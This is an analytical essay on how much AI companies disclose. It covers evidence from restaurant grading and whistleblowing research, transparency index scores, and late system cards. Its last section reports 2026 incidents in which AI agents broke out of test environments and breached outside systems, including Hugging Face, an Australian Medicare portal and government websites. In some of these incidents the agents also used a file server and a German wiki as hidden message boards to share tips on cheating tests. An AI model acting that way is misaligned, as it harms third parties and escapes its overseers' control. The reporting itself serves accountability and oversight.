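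Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion that hospitalisations fell relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison seems fairer, since those counties shared the outbreak. The insignificant result doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on illness. Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

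Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Those findings stand but now mean less, because the fall in illness was a large part of the evidence that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. They still show that a standard, compulsory and conspicuous grade changed where people ate and gave restaurants a reason to want a better one.

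Work on other cities supports this. Ho's earlier paper *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistency between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Presentation also matters. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp and San Francisco to post hygiene scores online. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. When the researchers added a warning message to the worst restaurants' pages, intentions fell by a further 9%, although the pages already showed the score. A dangerous test result deep inside a long system card may similarly have less effect than the same result at the top.

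### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) examined who uncovered every reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, only 6%.

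Employees were the largest of these groups, but they revealed fewer than one fraud in five. This study doesn't support replacing formal oversight with whistleblowers. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of the cases that came to light. The act pressed them to do better, and afterwards they found slightly more than half, though others still revealed the rest.

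The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. If employees knew of many others and said nothing, the 19% overstates how well they police their own companies. There is some reason to suspect this, because the paper concludes, as quoted in Business Ethics (2010), that auditors and analysts gain little by exposing fraud and that employees "seem to lose". The exceptions were journalists who worked on large cases and employees who could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that this reward for employees influenced detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits.

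### Reports made inside the company

Most whistleblowing research starts with cases that became public, so it misses problems that companies fixed quietly. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) instead studied nearly two million internal reports made at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which they obtained from a firm that runs the companies' hotlines. The reports covered problems such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation.

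Companies with more internal whistleblowing reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts, according to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In their own account of the work, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch explain that a high number of reports can reflect managers' efforts to catch problems early.

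The explanation is plausible, but companies were not randomly assigned to have busy hotlines. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, the hotline firm that supplied the data, Stubben and Welch reported that companies with more active systems were also more profitable and had been in business longer. These companies may simply be better run, and may attract fewer lawsuits for that reason, regardless of their hotlines. NAVEX also benefits from the finding because it sells hotlines, although the work later appeared in an academic journal.

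Many executives told Stubben and Welch that their goal was to have no whistleblowing reports. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the hotline exists or by making them afraid to use it. In a 2014 survey that Stubben and Welch cite, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. If an AI company announced that it had received no internal safety complaints, outsiders would therefore learn very little unless they could also find out how many employees knew about the reporting channel and what happened to the last few people who used it.

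Welch writes in another piece for NAVEX Global that second-hand reports proved more credible than people had assumed. An AI researcher may know about an alarming result only from a colleague, and a channel that accepts only first-hand evidence would exclude her report.

### What rewards do

Paying whistleblowers might attract either people with real evidence or opportunists. The False Claims Act, which lets Americans sue over fraud against their government and share in the proceeds, provides a good test. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) looks at appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue. Would-be whistleblowers did not choose these rulings, so a change in their behaviour afterwards is more likely to be due to the money.

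Larger incentives produced more lawsuits. The regulator also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger percentage of them, and a larger percentage ended in settlement. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, those percentages should have fallen. This is the best evidence here that rewards can increase the number of reports without lowering their quality, at least over the range of rewards that the courts' decisions created.

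In a 2019 version of the study, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos found that only 30% of the lawsuits ended in settlement and that only half of the whistleblowers had reported internally before going to the regulator. They accept that these figures raise a concern about meritless allegations. However, a whistleblower whose lawsuit ended without a settlement may have been right but lacked proof. Employees were also less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance, which were less likely to investigate complaints and more likely to retaliate. Some of those who went straight to the regulator were probably right to expect that their employer would ignore the complaint or retaliate.

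In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied what happens to whistleblowers afterwards, using court records, background checks and profiles from a professional networking site for up to 1,168 people. They estimate the expected reward at about $140,000 and argue that such payments help make up for lost income. But everyone in the sample had decided to sue. Employees who expected worse treatment may have kept quiet, so the sample probably understates what a typical employee risks.

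Rewards for whistleblowers may also prevent misconduct. According to Chicago Booth, a researcher named Lee estimates that exposure to state versions of the False Claims Act reduces a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%, and that the SEC's 2011 reward programme has had a similar effect. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd surveyed research on the information rewards bring in, their deterrent effect and their administrative costs, and called the evidence "rather encouraging".

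Larger rewards for whistleblowers may not always help. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by Zheng and Nan, in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could then fix it or report it to outsiders. Managers share the information when rewards are moderate but withhold it when rewards are very large, so nobody can fix the defect or report it. The model has no data behind it, but AI companies already have security reasons to restrict what employees see, so a manager who wanted to hide a problem would have a ready excuse.

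### What carries over to AI

Fraud and dirty kitchens are easier to judge than most AI dangers. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors deducted five points for food at the wrong temperature and three for evidence of cockroaches. A fraud breaks a known rule and usually leaves accounts that an investigator can check. But competent people often disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release, and releasing it may be lawful.

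False alarms are also much harder to tell from good warnings. Suppose 20 employees at different times each warn of a 5% chance of serious harm, and each estimate is correct. On average, no serious harm will follow 19 of the warnings. Researchers could not measure the quality of such reports by counting settlements, as Dey and colleagues did, and a company could describe all 19 as proof that its staff are alarmist.

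Rewards under the False Claims Act are a share of the money the government recovers, so a reckless but lawful release would produce no reward. The amounts also look small beside what some AI employees own. If a researcher holds $2 million in shares and thinks she has a one-in-four chance of losing them if she speaks out, her expected loss is $500,000, more than three times the $140,000 in the fraud study. Even if the law protects her job, a damaging report could reduce the value of her shares.

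There are so few frontier developers that a regulator can watch them closely, which it could never do with 20,000 restaurants. But if only a dozen people knew about a failed test, their employer can probably work out which of them reported it, so a promise of anonymity protects them less than it would a bookkeeper in a large corporation. There are also too few companies to study statistically. If one developer had more internal reports and fewer accidents than the rest, the difference could easily be due to chance.

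The evidence from restaurant grade cards applies only partly to AI. The cards influenced customers because everybody wanted the same thing from a kitchen and an outsider had measured it the same way everywhere. Leslie doubted that a grade would work as well for American health insurers, whose customers want different things, and warned that insurers might try to raise their grade even where its criteria were poor (reported in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Both objections apply more strongly to AI models, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test. A standard disclosure format would still make a missing result easy to notice.

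The evidence on whistleblowing applies best where an AI company has made a specific claim. If the company says it ran a test that it never ran, or left a safeguard on when it had switched it off, its statement can be compared with its records, much as in a fraud case. Employees are well placed to notice the discrepancy, and a regulator can check their reports without deciding how dangerous the model is. Rules requiring companies to state in advance which tests they will run and what results would stop a release would let regulators check more of the dangers this way. The rules would help little when a company has kept its promises but an employee thinks they were too weak.

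## How much AI companies publish about their models

Since 2023, a group of researchers led from Stanford has scored AI companies on how much they publish about their models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, so the index covers both frontier developers and smaller companies such as Writer, which sells models to businesses.

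*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company earns one point for each fact it discloses in enough detail, with no partial credit. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, human labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, what the company forbids and how it handles misuse.

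### How a company gets its score

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 developers to each write a report on their flagship model, answering every indicator. Seven agreed. The team also scored six companies that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, by searching their public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then dispute their scores. On average they clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by nearly 10 points.

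One indicator is whether a developer discloses the type and amount of the main hardware used to build its model. In 2024 Meta disclosed both, reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 in 2025, it reported 7.38 million hours of processing on H100 chips. Wan and colleagues count this as a step backwards because it leaves out the number of chips. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave exact numbers for two kinds of chip in 2024. In 2025 it gave only a rough total of 1,500 processors and an approximate split between Nvidia and Google, but its score didn't change.

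The scorers applied their rule correctly, but Meta's new answer may be more useful than its old one. Someone estimating how much computing power went into a model needs the total hours of processing, which a count of chips doesn't provide. A yes-or-no indicator can't show that difference, or that AI21's answer had become vaguer.

### The scores

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
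| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The 2025 average was 40.69, which many accounts report as 40. The 2023 and 2024 averages include some companies that the team did not score in 2025.

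Companies disclosed the least about their training data. On the five indicators about its size, languages, subject matter and availability, they earned 15% of the possible points on average, and eight of the thirteen companies earned none. They averaged 25% on how much people use their models and for what, and 26% on computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build. Companies scored much higher on terms of use, release procedures and advice to customers on using a model safely.

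Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, although OpenAI had reported such a check for GPT-4 in 2023. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues note that good capability scores help companies sell their models, whereas publishing risks may expose them to lawsuits.

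Companies have also become more willing to explain why they withhold information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers. But both companies, along with six others, disclosed enough about how they protect their model weights from theft to earn the point for that indicator. This supports the earlier argument that a company can describe its security in general terms without helping a thief much.

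IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would lose as little by doing so. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, a small sum by the standards of frontier developers, so its rivals have less to gain from learning how the model was built. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it, as the theory of proprietary costs predicts.

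A company's customers also seem to affect how much it discloses. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on a model may be liable for the model's mistakes, so it has reason to ask where the data came from. IBM advertises its openness to such buyers. Unravelling may be happening to a small extent in this part of the market, but only for facts that customers care about.

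### Has transparency really declined?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* takes its title from the fall from 58 to 41, but the three editions measured somewhat different things. In 2023 the team scored only what it could find in public, and companies could then object. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, which it published, so they could earn points by disclosing new information. Companies did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which probably explains most of that year's 21-point rise. Some of the new information was substantial, such as how much computing power a model had taken to train, while some was easy to disclose, such as that a company did not use human labour to create training data.

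In the 2025 edition, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a very general description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Other changes made points easier to earn. A company that lacks a fact, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, can now earn the point by saying so and naming who has it.

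The team also scored a different set of companies in 2025. The nine scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of only 6 points. The other 11 points of the headline fall came from the change in companies. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, and several companies with fairly high scores dropped out.

The decline is at least partly real, because seven of the nine companies scored lower and some had stopped disclosing specific facts. AI21 gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI described how it detected and punished misuse in GPT-4's system card, but included much less about enforcement in the card for o3, the model scored in 2025.

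Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is hard to interpret because the company wrote its own report in 2024, but the Stanford team had to compile the one for 2025. Mistral's flagship had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is better evidence of a real change, because Meta wrote its own report both times and released the weights of both models. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and it no longer disclosed the stages of training, the instructions it gave to people who created data, or which behaviours it had tried to prevent.

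In mid-October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 scores as the latest, so Stanford had apparently not yet published a 2026 edition of its index. The index therefore can't yet show whether companies became more open during 2026.

### Open weights and openness about method

Releasing a model's weights earns a company one point. On average, the five companies with open flagship models also did better on the other indicators, and they scored 50 overall, compared with 35 for the eight with closed models. But IBM and AI21 account for the whole difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are much more influential open developers, and they averaged about 30.

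The table gives the percentage of points that these three earned on several subjects in 2025, alongside two companies with closed models.

| Subject | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| How the company acquired its data | 17% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 8% |
| Size and content of the data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
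| Computing power | 11% | 44% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Risks | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Companies that release open weights are open about their models' design, partly because anyone who runs a model needs to know its architecture, but they disclose very little about data. All three companies disclosed how much data they had used, but none disclosed its languages or subject matter, or described it well enough for someone to recreate it. The three also published much less about risks and safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI did. Outsiders can fill some of that gap with their own tests, but only after the release and at their own expense.

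Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training data from a wider set of models. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and so has reason to judge open releases generously, but none of the sixteen notable ones it examined came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that most models also come without their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). IBM was the only company in the transparency index to release code that lets others train and run its model. Mozilla's example of fuller openness is a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. A publicly funded project has no competitors to worry about and doesn't need to recover its costs from sales.

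### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 three prominent models reached users without a system card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available, but the public was already using the model. After criticism, Google published a short card in mid-April and more detailed results later.

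OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A month later it opened a web page with safety test results for several of its models, including GPT-4.1. The page is a useful improvement because readers can compare models in one place, but it opened after customers had started building on GPT-4.1.

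xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a card. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Outsiders had only his word for this until a model card appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

All three companies had signed the Seoul commitments on transparency in 2024. In 2023, Google and OpenAI had also promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models, including safety tests. That promise covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and it set no deadline in days. A company could call a release experimental, or a model less than frontier, and argue that it had kept its promise. GPT-4.1 was less capable than OpenAI's best reasoning models, so a shorter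 report might have been enough. Google had no comparable excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it was presenting as its most intelligent model.

The documents all appeared within weeks of the criticism, so the companies could probably have published something at release, though none of these delays proves that a company was hiding a dangerous result. Requiring the card to appear before the first public user gets access, whatever the company calls the release, would remove most of the ambiguity.

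### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades from A+ to F. They can weight the indicators as they like, so a grade depends more on personal judgment than a Stanford score does.

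For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification, and xAI published some of its system prompts.

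These grades are a rather poor measure of disclosure, however. Five of the ten indicators in this area cover whether a company has joined an outside scheme or endorsed an outside statement. Companies get credit under one for completing the Institute's own survey, and under another for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised. A company could reject that statement and still publish every test result it has. Only two of the ten indicators concern technical documents about how models should behave.

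The index is more useful where it gets companies to state particular facts. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and it acknowledged that the testing finished "after some period of broad internal use". This is unflattering, and OpenAI could easily look worse than competitors that do the same thing but didn't disclose it. Graders who want candour should give credit for such answers even while criticising the practice.

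### What a score can show

Neither index checks whether what a company publishes is true, so a dishonest company could outscore an honest one that discloses less. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The Stanford researchers check whether a disclosure meets the wording of an indicator, but they can't inspect a company's servers to see whether it ran the test it describes.

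The total also gives every indicator the same weight. A company could stop publishing risk tests at release, start disclosing the water used in training, and keep the same score. OpenAI and DeepSeek had similar totals in 2025, at 35 and 32, but on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards OpenAI earned 7 points and DeepSeek 2. DeepSeek made up much of the difference by disclosing its model's design and its use of computing power.

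For judging whether companies withhold safety information, those ten indicators are a better guide than the total:

| Company | Points out of 10 for risks and safeguards, 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 9 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 7 |
| AI21 Labs | 6 |
| Amazon | 5 |
| Writer | 4 |
| Google | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 |
| Meta, Mistral | 1 |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, xAI | 0 |

On these ten indicators, OpenAI rises from seventh place to joint second. Its low overall score comes mainly from the upstream indicators, where the case for commercial secrecy is strongest. Meta and xAI don't have that excuse for their low scores on these ten. Ten indicators are a crude measure, and a company can get a point for naming its outside testers even if it gave them very little time to test.

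Some points are also easy to earn. A company can get one by publishing an organisational chart or saying that a supplier holds the energy figures. Stating that a contract forbids it to answer usually earns the point too, if the company is clear about the contract. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the six whose reports the Stanford team wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap reflects a general reluctance to disclose. But on six indicators that any outsider could check, such as whether the company had released its weights, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points. A good part of a company's score therefore seems to depend on whether its staff had time to write the report.

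### Whether scoring has changed what companies do

The best evidence that the Foundation Model Transparency Index has led companies to disclose more comes from its 2024 round, when every company that had also been in the first edition published something new. Wan and colleagues report that some companies set up internal procedures for responding to the index. In the 2025 round, companies also disclosed new information about how they protect model weights. An earlier study had found that 11 of the 16 companies that promised the White House to secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Eight of the 13 companies in the index now disclose some of their measures.

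AI21's score rose from 25 to 66 in two years and IBM's from 64 to 95 in one, which also suggests that some companies respond to being scored. IBM's answers include facts about cost, data and energy that most competitors refuse to give. They closely follow the format of the examples that the Stanford team supplied, so IBM may have written them to score well, but a common format also makes answers easier to compare. Nobody knows what the two companies would have published without the index, and both also had business customers to impress.

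Frontier developers have responded less. The five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, publishing scores will discourage very low ranks but do little to encourage further disclosure, and it did not keep xAI from ranking very low.

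Companies can also refuse to take part. The share of contacted developers that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the team did not score them. Declining probably hurt them less than a score of 14 would have. The Future of Life Institute's survey has the same problem. Five of nine companies completed it in 2026, and xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not. An index that scored every major developer and gave no points for missing answers would at least penalize companies as much for refusing to take part as for leaving questions unanswered.

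## How soon companies report their own failures

A transparency score measures how much a company publishes, but not whether it will report a failure it could have kept secret. Events in 2026 provide better evidence of that. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, repeatedly got into outside computer systems during training or testing. The owners of those systems and independent researchers sometimes noticed, so it is often possible to compare when a company knew about an incident with when it told anyone.

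| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | Who revealed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
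| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | From May, for about two months | June, according to outside researchers; OpenAI gave no date | – | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer | – | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | OpenAI, the press and outside researchers, at about the same time |
| Three breaches (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
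| Meta's incident | – | – | – | 5 August | – |
| Google's incident | May | – | – | September | The press |

### What OpenAI knew about Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't know whose agent it was. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time OpenAI linked the breach to its own models, around 20 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

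According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led the company to the agents' activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day. That looks quick, but OpenAI had little choice about going public by then. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges in a longer technical report, and would probably have worked out the rest.

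The technical report also gives some reason to believe that OpenAI's security staff had not known the intruders were the company's own agents. On 17 July the company, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, which would have been strange if the staff had known.

Other OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed that an agent was using an internal file server as a message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. When the agents' activity crashed that server on 4 July, security staff opened an incident, removed some of the agents' access and rebuilt the server. Testing then resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, and the agents broke into Hugging Face a week later. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have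 reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

When OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. If a reporting deadline runs from the day senior staff find out, a company gains by keeping bad news from them. If it runs from the day anyone sees an agent misbehave, the company would have to report constantly. One OpenAI employee told TIME that models had escaped their test environments before, according to The Decoder. A workable trigger might be the first time any employee sees an agent reach an outside system without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI's deadline would have run from late May. Its agents wrote their first known file to Hugging Face on 26 May, 46 days before the breach, although Metz and Stone report that OpenAI considers that period's activity unrelated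 to the later attack.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an investigation in September, called it "reckless" to continue testing after detecting the agents' behaviour. The late-May sighting partly supports him, but it doesn't show that the people who let the tests continue knew about it. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, did not determine when the company became aware of it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

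### 84 days in Australia

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*.

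OpenAI took up to 55 of those 84 days to find the breach and at least 29 to tell the agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from papers that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

It is hard to blame OpenAI much for the time it spent searching, at least once it had begun. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion into its own portal and might never have found out without OpenAI's search, which counts in the company's favour.

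The 29 days are much harder to defend. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But Services Australia saw the email on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability by 15 September, with a weekend in between. OpenAI had the harder job, because it was reviewing many incidents at once, while the agency had OpenAI's description to work from. But OpenAI didn't need to be certain before warning the agency of a possible problem.

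The warning mattered because Services Australia needed it to decide whether to take the portal offline. The agency did so on the day it confirmed the vulnerability, and could have done so in August if it had been warned then. OpenAI knew of the open vulnerability in a government server for about 34 days, and the agency's handling accounts for only the last five.

OpenAI also sent the message to a public mailbox for cybersecurity tips, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day, so nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Another eight days passed before the prime minister's office heard. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said incident reports must be timely, complete and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's did not meet these requirements.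 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

The government, not OpenAI, was responsible for roughly the last two weeks of the delay in telling the public. The tabled papers show that its staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, which is a reasonable request from a victim that is still checking its systems.

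### What others revealed first

In May, OpenAI agents began using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in tests. The researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd found these messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Reuters reported the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

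OpenAI probably knew long before that. Visitors from OpenAI internet addresses came to the site in June, and the agents' posts then fell sharply, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also complained, with some justification, that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it read the findings before publication. But its denial did not address the employees' claim about executives, and the company did not say in its statement on the wiki when it had learned of the incident.

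The company defended itself by saying it had already disclosed similar behaviour. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, published on 26 August, it explained that agents would often leave a note "in some external system", which other agents then found and used to collaborate, and it gave an invented web address as an illustration. That description could help researchers studying how agents behave, but it didn't help the moderator of DseWiki, who had been deleting the agents' pages in June while the agents made backup copies.

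The incidents on US government websites are harder to classify. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. The New York Times also reported these incidents, along with an attempted hack of an Education Department website. The research lab Transluce had traced the failed attempt to agents that appeared to come from OpenAI, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). OpenAI was still investigating the attempt.

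OpenAI had privately told the agencies about the incidents in the preceding weeks, and described none of them as a breach. The SEC and the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, also said they knew of no access to private information. So OpenAI seems to have found at least some of the problems itself and warned the agencies before the press coverage. Transluce still found new details using data on the open web and passed them to OpenAI.

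Other developers have shorter records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). This is the clearest case in the table of a company revealing a breach of another organisation's systems before anyone forced it to. But it came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, when politicians and journalists were already asking what other agents had done. Meta's incident became public on 5 August. Google's happened during a test in May, and Google confirmed it in September, only after a press report.

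Companies have also published reports of incidents that apparently harmed no one outside the company. In July OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by a long-running model during limited internal use, in a notice quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports on its agents' misbehaviour.

Outsiders can usually discover only incidents that leave traces outside the company, so they would mostly reveal incidents with victims even if companies treated all their failures alike. Their revelations therefore don't show that companies volunteer the harmless incidents and hide the ones with victims. The timing of OpenAI's response to the wiki incident is stronger evidence. OpenAI confirmed the incident within a day of the Reuters story, so it evidently had not needed further weeks of investigation to say that its agents were responsible.

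### Reasons for delay

Companies often say they didn't know about a failure. This was largely true of the people in charge at OpenAI during the Hugging Face breach, but partly because of the company's own choices. Sources told Reuters that staff struggled to keep up with the volume of test data, and that by default nobody monitored the separate system on which the models ran. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be a little generous, since the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

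A rule that requires companies to report only the failures they know about would therefore favour companies that don't look for them. This is a real case of the problem in the earlier example, where a company can avoid disclosing a bad test result by not running the test.

A company that is still investigating a failure has a better excuse for withholding details than for withholding a warning. It can tell a website's owner that an agent may have entered a system on a certain date, and send corrections later. It might reasonably delay a public statement until it knows which agent was responsible, because a false accusation or reassurance is hard to take back.

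Protecting the victim is also a good reason to delay publication until the security flaw is fixed. According to Education Week, OpenAI says its notices may tell organisations about a weakness they want to fix, even when there was no security incident. But this is a reason to tell the victim sooner, so it can't justify waiting a month to tell Services Australia.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation in the wiki case, which was that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, OpenAI's term for models acting against their developers' intentions. The lack of a standard might excuse some uncertainty about what belongs in a public report, but it is a weak excuse for failing to acknowledge a specific incident on a real website, particularly as the European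 Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the wiki. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the report.

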